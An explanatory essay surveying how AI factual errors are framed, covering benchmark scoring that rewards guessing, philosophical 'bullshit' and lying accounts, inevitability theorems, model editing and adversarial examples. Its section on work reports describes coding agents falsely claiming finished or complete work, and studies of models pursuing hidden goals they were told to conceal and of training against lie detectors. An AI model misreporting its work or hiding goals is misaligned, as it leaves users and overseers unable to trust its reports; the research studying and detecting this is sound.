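Kalai and colleagues used a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how often people will ask a model about birthdays it has never seen. Suppose a naturalist catches 100 butterflies, and 20 of them are the only specimens of their species in the catch. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is then about 20 percent. Similarly, if 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, about 20 percent of further birthday questions should concern people whose birthdays are not in the text. A calibrated model should then err on at least about 20 percent of birthday questions, and most of these predicted errors are about birthdays it never saw rather than ones it saw once.

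The 20 percent figure is approximate because of correction terms, which shrink as the training data grows. Even with perfect calibration, they lower the figure by around 12 percentage points with a million training examples, but by only about one point with a billion. The theorem also assumes that people's questions cover the same things, in the same proportions, as the training text. According to Kalai and colleagues, experiments by Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns largely confirmed the relationship.

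The bound predicts few invented citations, because publications usually appear in many places, such as reference lists and authors' web pages, so few of them should be facts seen only once. Yet invented citations have been a prominent problem. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which gives only a minimum. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks are worse than databases at storing references. The best-known part of their theory may therefore explain rather little about an error like *Varghese*.

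On this account of pretraining, the same process that produces Einstein's birthday correctly also produces a false date for someone the model has no information about, so the false date is not a malfunction. Some systems can avoid such errors, although the errors are often called inevitable. A program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and responds "I don't know" to everything else never invents a fact. But it is badly calibrated as a model of text, because people write about much more than those questions.

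### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage this. A typical benchmark gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 25 percent chance of being right scores 0.25 points on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. Even guessing a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, gives a higher average score than leaving the answer blank. Developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by such scores, so their choices favor models that guess.

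Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Those nine included MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and SWE-bench, which tests programming. The tenth, WildBench, rates replies from 1 to 10, but under its instructions an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a fair reply that contains hallucinations.

The effect is clear in two OpenAI models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran both on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, for *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work, published in *Nature*. The last column of the table is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

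| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |

Judged by accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, although more than three-quarters of its answers were false. The usual scoring can therefore favor the less reliable model. It is harder to establish whether leaderboards are the main reason developers kept releasing models that guess, because we can't observe what they would have released under different scoring.

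### Making wrong answers cost something

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and printing the rule in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is c, the expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is above 0 exactly when c is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points. A model that is 60 percent confident should expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points from answering, against 0 for abstaining. At 95 percent confidence, it should expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so it should answer.

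Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. Several Indian entrance exams use or have used them, and the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues add that test makers should state the penalty in the question, because otherwise nobody can say how cautious a good model should be. They also recommend changing the major benchmarks themselves, since an extra hallucination test has little effect when every other test rewards guessing.

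To see whether the rule would change which methods look good, they tried a simple fix on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether the two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. This is close to semantic entropy with two samples, so researchers who describe errors as guessing used much the same tool as those who describe them as confabulation.

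Under ordinary scoring, the fix lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer judging it by accuracy would reject it. Grok 4's accuracy fell from 49 to 36 percent. With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, Grok 4's average score rose from 0.02 to 0.21. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the fix helped all four models at every penalty tried, including zero. At zero, however, Kalai and colleagues had the model choose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so that result doesn't show that abstaining helps under ordinary scoring.

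The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores without the fix, so they would have done better to decline every question.

### Training a model to follow the stated threshold

A developer could train the rule into the model instead of relying on instructions. Wu and colleagues tried this with reinforcement learning, giving the model a different threshold with each question, but the thresholds did not affect its behavior. They attributed this to the noise of training on so many thresholds at once, and other researchers argued that one model may lack the capacity to handle them all. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to a step in the training calculations.

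Wu and colleagues used GRPO, a method that has the model answer each question several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If half the answers are right and half are wrong, the rewards are 1 and −1 with a threshold of 0.5, and 1 and −9 with a threshold of 0.9. This scaling turns both pairs into 1 and −1, so the heavier penalty makes no difference. It can make a difference only in a group that contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

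He and colleagues removed the division. They also gradually scaled down the rewards for high thresholds during training, because very large penalties would otherwise have dominated training. They built the resulting model on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the model's abstentions across eight benchmarks rose from about 19 to 49 percent, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68 to 81 percent. Models trained with three other methods hardly changed.

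This is good evidence that one model can adjust its caution on request, although it reached only 81 percent when the user had asked for 90. At the matching penalty of 9 points, it too would have scored better on average by answering nothing.

### How far benchmarks have changed

Some tests now penalize wrong guesses. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a prominent example from the testing company Artificial Analysis, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of correct ones. Answering therefore raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above 0.5. When the test launched in November 2025, leading models scored only slightly above 0, according to Artificial Analysis (2025).

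The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread because it is the share of wrong answers among only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported that Gemini 3 Pro Preview led with a net score of 13 despite a hallucination rate of 88 percent. The model got 54 percent of the questions right, so it answered about 40 percent of all questions wrongly (88 percent of the remaining 46 percent).

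By autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11 percent. Those figures imply that it answered about 59 percent of the questions correctly and 5 percent incorrectly, and left the rest unanswered or only partly answered. The newer version dropped questions that had become too easy, so the comparison probably understates the progress. Most of the gain in net score came from replacing wrong answers with abstentions, though better knowledge surely helped.

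Developers have adopted such scores too. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, gives correct minus incorrect answers as the main measure of factual accuracy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) included AA-Omniscience among its measures of factuality, a year after the index said that hallucination benchmarks had "struggled to gain traction".

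The combined scores that attract most attention have changed less. *AA Intelligence Index* (Raschka, 2026) lists the weights in version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis' overall ranking. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10 percent and avoiding hallucinations for 5 percent, down from 6.25 percent in version 4. Even this small weight discourages unsure guesses. For a model that gets 60 percent of the questions right and has a hallucination rate of 11 percent, one more guess raises the combined score only if the model is at least 59 percent confident. But that holds for just one of the index's nine tests. Another, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, counts for 10 percent and is scored right or wrong. Kalai and colleagues most want the main tests to state a range of penalties in their questions, and none of these benchmarks does that.

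### The cost of leaving questions unanswered

A model can reach a hallucination rate of 0 by declining every question, so the rate means little without the number of correct answers. Users need to know how many correct answers a cautious model withholds for each error it avoids.

GPT-5-mini lost few correct answers on SimpleQA by declining questions. When Kalai and colleagues told it to make its best guess, it answered almost every question. Correct answers rose from 16.0 to 21.8 percent and wrong ones from 20.8 to 76.7 percent. If its other answers stayed much the same, it got only about one in ten of the previously declined questions right. This also counts against the misfire picture for questions of this kind, since the model didn't give the right answer to most of them, at least in a single attempt.

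The model that He and colleagues trained lost more correct answers. Multiplying their averages gives a rough estimate that, per 100 questions, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 cut wrong answers from about 26 to 10 and correct ones from about 55 to 41. The user lost nearly one correct answer for each error avoided. That may be a good trade for a lawyer, who could face sanctions for one false citation, but a poor one for somebody collecting quiz ideas. Kalai and colleagues admit that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so the developer usually has to choose one.

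Abstention also depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that wrong answers can come from familiar human misconceptions as well as from random guessing. A model that has learned a popular myth may repeat it confidently in every sample, and then neither semantic entropy nor a stated penalty will make it abstain.

When a system detects that its answer is uncertain, it can search for a source instead of giving up, as Farquhar and colleagues suggested. The user may only have to wait longer. Kalai and colleagues add that searches sometimes find nothing useful, and that a test that scores answers only as right or wrong will still reward the model for guessing in those cases.

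## Bullshit and lying: the speaker's attitude to truth

Writers who call an error a hallucination or a confabulation treat it as an honest mistake. The words *bullshit* and *lying* describe the speaker's attitude to truth. *Bullshit* implies that the model has no concern for truth, while *lying* implies that it contradicts what it takes to be true. People who think chatbots bullshit tend to advise users to check everything and rely on chatbots less. Those who think chatbots lie work on training models to be honest or on detecting when they aren't.

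### Speech without concern for truth

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from lying in his 1986 essay "On Bullshit". A liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, but a bullshitter ignores it. For example, a student who hasn't done the reading may try to sound knowledgeable in class, and may say some true things by luck. In a passage quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt wrote that the bullshitter necessarily tries to deceive us about "his enterprise", as the student does by pretending to report on a book.

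Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, philosophers at the University of Glasgow, applied this idea to chatbots in their 2024 paper "ChatGPT is bullshit". They define *soft bullshit* as speech produced without concern for truth and without any intention to mislead people about what the speaker is doing. *Hard bullshit* includes that intention. They are confident that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because either it has no intentions, and so does not intend to tell the truth, or its intentions come from its design, which aims at humanlike text. Their case for hard bullshit is more tentative. Training selected ChatGPT for seeming like a normal conversation partner, and some philosophers think that selection can give a thing a purpose.

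Their argument also attacks the misfire picture:

1. A language model writes by estimating which token is likely to come next.
2. It does this in the same way whether the resulting statement is true or false.
3. Its developers designed it to produce convincing text, which is often true only because people often write true things.
4. A false statement is therefore normal output, and there is no truth-seeking process that could have misfired.

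On this view, ChatGPT is bullshitting even when it is right. Hicks, Humphries and Slater also reject "confabulation" because it suggests that the model fills gaps only when it is wrong.

### The claim that all output is hallucination

A related claim is that everything a language model writes is a hallucination, including the parts that happen to be true. This resembles the word's old use in image processing, where even accurate pixels were called hallucinated. Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) come close to this claim in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*. They argue that hallucination follows from the design of the transformer, the network behind most language models, because it relates words only to other words and not to the world. A model asked how Galileo's lessons influenced Aristotle's philosophy may write a fluent explanation, although Aristotle died nearly 1,900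 years before Galileo was born.

Ackermann and Emanuilov concede that the same model often gives both men's dates correctly when asked for them. The example fits the misfire picture well, because the model had the relevant facts and failed to use them. They also concede that newer models are less likely to make this mistake, but say that further training and retrieval only mask the underlying flaw. If every improvement counts as masking, it is hard to see what evidence could count against the claim.

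They also argue that a transformer cannot decline to answer because it must always produce another token. But those tokens can spell out "I don't know", and GPT-5-mini declined to answer more than half of the questions on SimpleQA.

Widening "hallucination" to cover both *Varghese* and a real court decision also creates a practical problem, because a lawyer then needs another word for the case that doesn't exist.

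### Does a shared process show indifference?

Hicks, Humphries and Slater are right that true and false statements come from the same process, but this doesn't show that the process is indifferent to truth. A thermometer works the same way in the shade, where it shows the air temperature, and in direct sun, where it reads too high, but its readings still depend on the air temperature. To learn whether a process tracks the truth, we have to look at what shaped it and how often it is right.

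Post-training can select for accuracy, for example by rewarding correct answers in mathematics. If selection for humanlike conversation can give ChatGPT a purpose, selection for correct answers can too. The model that He and colleagues trained declined more questions when the user demanded more confidence, so its behavior depended on its chance of being right.

The charge that models are indifferent to truth is stronger where graders can't easily check the answer. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) cites evidence that training on human ratings can make models more convincing without making them correspondingly more accurate. A model could therefore track the truth well in mathematics and badly in a field where raters reward confidence. The misfire picture could also be wrong, because training that rewards accuracy does not guarantee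 a reliable process.

The word "bullshit" is also open to Sariyar's objection that it presumes an agent with an attitude toward the truth. Soft bullshit seems to escape the objection because it requires only a lack of concern for truth. Hicks, Humphries and Slater acknowledge that a rock lacks this concern too, but reply that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces text that looks like statements. A pocket calculator also does this, and it is almost always right despite having no concern for truth, so we can't infer from a machine's lack of concern how often it is wrong.

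Sariyar would look for truthfulness in the system around the model, including its sources and the tests it has to pass. Many uses, such as drafting a tactful refusal, hardly depend on factual accuracy.

The bullshit framing implies that users should be wary of every output, including the true ones. They should check factual claims elsewhere and avoid using chatbots for work that nobody will check. Mata's lawyers would have avoided their mistake by following this advice. But Hicks, Humphries and Slater were too pessimistic about retrieval. They expected a model to use documents mainly to make its text more convincing, but retrieval reduced errors in the legal research tools that Magesh and colleagues tested.

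### What the inevitability theorems prove

Some writers use mathematical proofs to argue that hallucinations will never go away. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) discusses two such results from 2024. In one, Xu and colleagues proved that, for some possible set of correct answers, any language model will be wrong on infinitely many inputs, however well its developers train it.

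The proof uses a diagonal argument. In a simple version, we number all possible language models 1, 2, 3 and so on, which we can do because every model is a computer program. We number all possible inputs in the same way. Then we invent a "truth" in which every answer to input 1 is correct except model 1's, and every answer to input 100 is correct except those of models 1 to 100. Each input still has correct answers, because there are infinitely many possible texts. But every model is wrong on the input with its own number and on all later inputs.

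Banerjee and colleagues built an example from the halting problem, the task of working out whether a given program will eventually stop, which no program can do in every case. They concluded that people will have to live with hallucinations.

The diagonal argument applies to every computer program that answers questions, including an ordinary database, so it does not show a weakness specific to language models. Under the argument, "I don't know" is also not always an acceptable answer. If it were, a program that always gave that answer would never hallucinate.

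Suzuki and colleagues reply that users care about the probability of an error, which can be tiny even when the number of bad inputs is infinite. Suppose half of all users ask question 1, a quarter ask question 2, an eighth ask question 3, and so on. A model that answers the first 20 questions correctly and the rest wrongly fails on infinitely many questions, but users would see an error only about once in a million questions asked.

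They proved that enough good training data can make the probability of error as small as anyone likes, whatever the correct answers are. Their proof uses a program called Rote Memorizer, which stores the questions and answers from its training data and returns a blank for any other question. With enough data, it will have stored nearly all the short questions that people are likely to ask, and very long questions are rare.

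The proof assumes that every training answer is correct and that users' questions follow the same distribution as the training questions. It can also require an enormous amount of data, since even an alphabet of 26 letters and a space allows more than 10^28 texts of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues use the program to show that troublesome hallucinations in practice are due to the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument, and they don't recommend building it.

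They are right about that, but neither theorem predicts how often a real chatbot errs. The inevitability result would hold even if a chatbot made only one error in a billion questions, and the reply would hold even if errors were frequent at any amount of data a developer could afford. The theorem of Kalai and colleagues is more informative here, because it ties a minimum error rate to how often facts appear in the training text.

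### Reports of work that nobody did

Accusations of lying often concern agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks and then report what they did. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged code, passed 225 tests and reported "Done". It had put the work on a different branch from the one the user asked about, so the job was unfinished. In that study, 69 percent of the unfaithful claims overstated success.

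Smyth and colleagues measured how often this happens when the task is long but feasible. They gave 12 models five review tasks, such as checking a billing service for security flaws, and recorded which files each agent opened. They counted a file as covered if the agent saw even one line found only in that file. In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent failed to cover at least one file. In 52.8 percent of these incomplete runs, it explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27.5 percent it did not mention the gap. It disclosed the gap in the remaining 19.6 percent.

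Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 percent of the defects, while agents that had covered every file missed 32 percent. These rates come from tasks designed to demand thorough reading, so they shouldn't be applied to all agent work.

Ignorance is a less plausible explanation when an agent misreports its work than when a chatbot invents a birthday, because the record of what the agent did is already in its input. The misreport still doesn't prove that the agent lied, since it might have lost track of the record. Smyth and colleagues avoid any judgment about intent.

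Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, propose a stricter test for what they call an "honesty bug", an explicit claim that conflicts with the model's own judgment at that moment, in a situation that calls for faithful reporting. If a model's reasoning contains "One test failed" and its report says that all tests passed, that is evidence of an honesty bug. If there is no evidence of the model's judgment, the verdict is "inconclusive". An invented reference that the model judges to be real is an error but not an honesty bug, so whether ChatGPT lied about *Varghese* depends on whether it judged the case to be real.

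### Training models to admit faults

If models sometimes withhold what they know, developers can try to train them to disclose it. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) tested whether training a model to admit small errors would also make it admit to something more serious. They wrote 385 school-level questions and trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on two examples of each, one with a right answer and one with a wrong answer. In each of the 770 examples, the user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly.

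Next, the researchers gave the model tasks with a hidden goal and told it to keep the goal confidential. In one, it acted as a tutor while trying to obtain the user's email address. In another, it had to book only American Airlines flights, even though those flights cost far more. Afterward, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden goal. They scored its answers with F1, which combines the share of hidden goals that the model disclosed with the share of its disclosures that were true. The trained model scored 0.98 out of 1, while the untrained model never disclosed a hidden goal and scored 0.

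The training made the model confess but did not stop it from pursuing the secret goals. The result is also weak evidence about invented facts. The secret goals were written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to disclose text it had been given. To admit that *Varghese* was invented, a model would have to recognize that no such case existed.

A 2026 follow-up by Chaurasia, Tan and Li found a serious side effect. The original method used wrong answers from outside the model, so the model was learning to state falsehoods before admitting them. After similar training, GPT-4.1 gave wrong answers to 48 percent of new factual questions that the original model had answered correctly. Training on the model's own mistakes instead reduced this to 11 percent, but the honesty no longer carried over well. This version was no better at confessing than the original model when told to defend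 a wrong answer and conceal the mistake. Chaurasia and colleagues concluded that the original method is useful for auditing a model but not for training one that people will use.

It can also be unclear what honesty training teaches. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tested it on Chinese models that withhold politically sensitive information. Training on Alpaca, a general dataset of instructions and answers not designed to teach honesty, also produced high honesty scores. When the researchers had the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrite Alpaca's answers, most of the gain disappeared. The models may have learned the values of whoever wrote the answers rather than a general habit of honesty.

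A general habit of dishonesty may be equally hard to instill. In *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, Africa and Pfau (2026) had a model guess the gender of bloggers from their writing, then trained it on its own reasoning with either the right or the wrong conclusions. Both kinds of training had nearly the same effect on unrelated tests of honesty. Even examples chosen because the model's internal states often pointed to the right answer had only a weak effect. The evidence is limited because there were only 34 such examples, but it counts against picturing a model as a liar whose small lies lead to bigger ones.

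### Catching lies

To test a lie detector, researchers need cases in which they know what the model believes. Cooney, Africa and Irving found in *Did you lie?* that many models trained to lie for such tests did not verifiably believe the opposite of what they said. A detector may fail on such a model because the model is not lying. Cooney and colleagues built 13 test models and used the models' written reasoning to check their hidden beliefs.

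Detectors also have to work on lies unlike those they were trained on, which researchers at Anthropic report earlier detectors failed to do. The researchers trained models to answer "did you lie?" about their own lies, then tested them on other types of lie.

Another risk is that a model trained with a detector may learn to evade it. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that this training reduced deception when the detector caught a large share of lies and other conditions held, including limits on how far training could move the model from its starting point.

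Developers can sometimes check an agent's final report without settling what the agent believes, by comparing the report with the record of the agent's actions, as Smyth and colleagues recommend. The bullshit framing calls for this kind of checking, but a program can do much of it, so the user doesn't have to repeat the whole review. Such checks may be needed even after honesty training. After its o3 model made false claims about its own actions, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded honest admissions of failure, yet the later GPT-5.6 models that Smyth and colleagues tested gave misleading reports in 93.6 percent of their incomplete runs.

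## Bugs: local defects to find and patch

Comparing an agent's report with a log of its actions is ordinary software practice. Developers who call a model's errors bugs want to apply software practice to the rest of its behavior too. They reproduce a failure, look for the faulty part, repair it and check that the failure doesn't come back.

### What the word assumes

In *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science*, Dijkstra (1988) urged programmers to say "error" instead of "bug", to put the blame on whoever made the mistake. The change also keeps people from calling a program with one bug "almost correct", because a program with an error is wrong.

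A program can only be wrong relative to a specification, a statement of what it should do. Dijkstra called a program and its specification two halves of a conjecture. He wanted programmers to prove that the program meets its specification, because testing can reveal bugs but cannot prove that there are none.

Nobody can do this for a chatbot, because there is no formal specification of every true answer. Its developers wrote the training code but not whatever produced *Varghese*. Dijkstra's point about responsibility still applies, because the developers chose the data and the scoring. His verdict is less useful, because it would count every language model as wrong for making some false statements, and a user needs to know how often a model is wrong and on which subjects.

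Calling a false answer a bug therefore assumes that someone can say what the right output was, that the fault is in one place, and that fixing it won't break anything else. The last assumption is risky even for ordinary software. Dijkstra stressed that changing a single bit of a program can have drastic consequences, which is a good reason to rerun old tests after every fix.

### Tests that keep failures from returning

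The bug metaphor works best when a failure is easy to recognize. Suppose a legal chatbot invents a case. Even without knowing why, an engineer can save the exact input, model version and sampling settings, then rerun the model with them until the failure reappears. The engineer can then add the input to the tests that every later version must pass before release.

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought this approach to language software with a method called CheckList. They argued that accuracy on held-out examples, the usual measure, often overestimates how well a system works. CheckList instead has testers list the abilities a system needs, such as handling negation, and write tests for each. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes its three types of test, illustrated here for a program that labels restaurant reviews positive or negative:

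- A *minimum functionality test* is a set of simple cases for one ability. The program should label "The food was not good" negative.
- An *invariance test* makes a change that should not matter. Replacing "Chicago" with "Dallas" should leave the label as it was.
- A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should move the result a certain way. Adding "The waiter was rude" should not make a review more positive.

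In one study, a team responsible for a commercial program of this kind used CheckList and found new bugs, even though they had already tested it extensively. In another, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests as people without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

Developers test models before release and publish some of the scores, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview. An average score can hide a failure that CheckList would expose, because a new version may do better overall but miss some questions the old one got right.

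Chatbots are harder to test than review classifiers because their answers vary from run to run. If a model invents a court case in one run out of a hundred, 20 runs of the same test will miss the problem about 82 percent of the time. A model can also pass a test without the fault being repaired. A developer could train it to say that *Varghese* does not exist, and it might still invent other cases.

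### Changing a fact inside the model

A programmer who finds a wrong value in a table can overwrite it. *Model editing* attempts the same with a language model, by altering chosen weights, the internal numbers that training adjusted. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization*, give the example of changing a model's answer about the Prime Minister of the United Kingdom from Boris Johnson to Keir Starmer. The most common approach works as follows:

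1. Researchers choose a few layers of the network where they believe it stores facts. They treat a grid of weights in each layer, W, as a lookup table. The model's internal activity for "United Kingdom" is a list of numbers called the key, k. Multiplying it by W gives another list, the value v, which carries the information that leads to "Boris Johnson".
2. They find a new value, v*, that leads the model to answer "Keir Starmer".
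3. They collect keys K₀ and values V₀ for a large sample of other text, to represent the knowledge that should stay the same.
4. They compute a change to the weights, Δ, that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖(W + Δ)k − v*‖² + β‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖²

The first term measures how far the edited model's output is from the new answer, and the second measures how much the edit disturbs everything else. A larger β protects old knowledge more but makes the edit more likely to fail.

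The second term is necessary because keys overlap. Suppose each key has length 1 and a simple edit adds an amount d to the value for "United Kingdom". If another fact's key has an overlap (a dot product) of 0.6 with the "United Kingdom" key, the edit also adds 0.6d to that fact's value. The edit leaves a fact's value unchanged only if the overlap is 0.

Liu and colleagues worked out that a single edit moves the model's value by E/(1 + E) of the intended change, or two-thirds of the way when E = 2. E, the "editability", is higher when the key lies in directions that little other knowledge uses. In their tests with a fixed level of protection, edits with low E tended to fail but did little damage, while those with high E usually succeeded but disturbed more unrelated facts.

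### A new Prime Minister with the old one's spouse

A person who learns that Starmer has replaced Johnson as Prime Minister can work out that the Prime Minister's spouse is now Victoria Starmer, not Carrie Johnson, and that the predecessor is now Rishi Sunak, not Theresa May. They can also work out that Johnson's birthplace is still New York.

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) call such consequences ripple effects in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. They built tests for these effects and found that the main editing methods often failed to make consistent changes. According to *RIPPLECOT* (2024), edited models did worst on two-step questions, such as the one about the spouse. Another study found that edited models did even worse as the number of steps grew.

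The lookup-table account suggests why. The edit changes what the model retrieves for "United Kingdom", but a question about which office Keir Starmer holds uses a different key. To name Starmer's predecessor, the model also needs information about Sunak. If its training data ended before Sunak took office, changing one fact cannot supply his name.

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) measured these effects on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model. It compared three methods: ROME, an early editing method; AlphaEdit, a newer one that tries to limit each edit to directions that existing knowledge doesn't use; and SCR, which leaves the weights unchanged and retrieves the new fact as text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Implied facts" includes inferences from the edited fact.

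| Method | Edited fact | Same question reworded | Unrelated facts | Implied facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 3 | 3 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME, single edits | 36 | 42 | 3 | 18.0 |
| ROME, successive edits | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaEdit, single edits | 43 | 24 | 13.5 | 8.9 |
| AlphaEdit, successive edits | 46 | 35 | 8 | 7.6 |
| SCR, successive updates | 90 | 90 | 15.5 | 45.3 |

After successive edits with AlphaEdit, the model gave the new answer to 46 percent of the edited questions but got only 7.6 percent of the implied facts right, little better than with no edit. The gap was wider on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which gave the new answer 69.5 percent of the time but got only 8.6 percent of the implied facts right. Editing explains only part of the shortfall, because the reasoning model missed more than half of the implied facts even with the new fact in its input.

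Edited reasoning models often produced the outdated fact again while reasoning, which undid the edit. Some also generated plausible but made-up explanations that kept their reasoning coherent, so repairing one false answer could produce others.

### Hundreds or thousands of repairs

Software projects receive many patches, and a model that people use for years would need many edits. Ten edits with ROME lowered the reasoning model's average accuracy on mathematics tests by less than 3 points, but 100 edits eliminated almost all of its accuracy. AlphaEdit left these scores nearly unchanged.

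Models that write programs can break in the same way. In *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* (2025), researchers edited such models to use updated programming interfaces. After successive edits with ROME and three other methods, the models solved no tasks in most settings, even with five attempts at each. One model produced "defdefdef" over and over. With GRACE, which stores the updates outside the original weights, models still solved 52 to 58 percent of the tasks.

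Liu and colleagues made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, one at a time. Most earlier studies had stopped at 1,000 to 5,000. With AlphaEdit, the model's score fell to zero on both the edited facts and unrelated ones. They then identified the directions that account for most of the variation in the model's internal activity on Wikipedia text, and blocked edits from changing anything along them. With this protection, AlphaEdit's success rate on the edited facts rose from 0 to 77.8 percent.

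*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also traces the collapse to damage in dominant directions, and reports that protecting these preserves much of a model's general ability through as many as 20,000 edits. Ren and colleagues instead point to the weakest directions, where the normal signal is so faint that even a small change can swamp it. Both explanations could be right, since Zhang and colleagues analyzed the weights and Ren and colleagues analyzed the activity those weights produce.

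These results show that collapse is avoidable, at least on small models. But Liu and colleagues mainly tested the edited facts, rewordings of them and unrelated facts, so their results give little evidence about whether a model edited to name a new Prime Minister would also name the right spouse. Retrieval currently looks like the better way to keep facts up to date, although it makes each answer slower. Editing remains attractive when that delay matters and the list of corrections is short.

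### Bugs or features in image recognition

Researchers in image recognition have disputed whether a classifier's errors on *adversarial examples* are faults at all. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier err. For instance, a change too small for a person to notice can make a classifier label a photograph of a dog as a cat. Many researchers used to see these errors as aberrations caused by chance patterns in the training data or by the enormous number of possible images. On that view, better models would make fewer of them.

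Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that the classifier was responding to real patterns that people don't use. They defined a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labeled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y × f(x) > 0

so that it tends to point to the correct label. It is *robust* if the average stays above 0 even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. A dog's ears are robust in this sense, because tiny changes to the pixels cannot remove them. A faint texture that is common in dog pictures may be useful without being robust.

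To test this, Ilyas and colleagues ran an experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier.
2. They assigned each training picture a new class, either at random or by a fixed rule that might, for instance, turn every dog into a cat.
3. They altered each picture very slightly until the classifier put it in the new class, and gave it that label. To a person, the result was a dog labeled "cat".
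4. They trained a new classifier from scratch on these pictures alone and tested it on normal pictures with correct labels.

If the alterations exploited only quirks of the first classifier, the second classifier should have learned nothing useful from them. Random guessing would score 10 percent, and normal training gave 95.3 percent. The second classifier scored 63.3 percent when the new labels were random and 43.7 percent when they followed the fixed rule. The 43.7 percent is more striking because, under the fixed rule, everything a person could see in the training pictures suggested the wrong label.

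This changed what counted as a repair. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not favor ears over a faint texture if both predict the label, so Ilyas and colleagues concluded that developers must build human preferences about features into training. Adversarial training, an existing method, does this by altering the training pictures to mislead the model as much as possible and teaching it to classify them correctly. *Ignition Phase* (2025) lists later work motivated by the same view, including constraints on what a model's internal representations may contain.

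### The published objections

Three months later, the journal *Distill* published six comments on the work. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that the commenters, two of whom were skeptical at first, reproduced many of the experiments without a failed attempt. They disagreed more about how to interpret the results.

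Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the alterations had added faint traces of visible features, such as the new class's shape. When the labels were random, the new classifier reached 88 percent accuracy, and such traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of that. Goh found no evidence of this effect when the labels followed the fixed rule, so the main conclusion still held.

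Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that fooled one classifier while ten others, trained the same way from different random starting points, still gave the right answer. These examples fooled their target 98.6 percent of the time but a newly trained classifier only 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 52.1 percent for standard adversarial examples. When Nakkiran repeated the fixed-rule experiment with them, the classifier trained on them scored 2.5 percent on normal pictures, so it had learned nothing useful from them.

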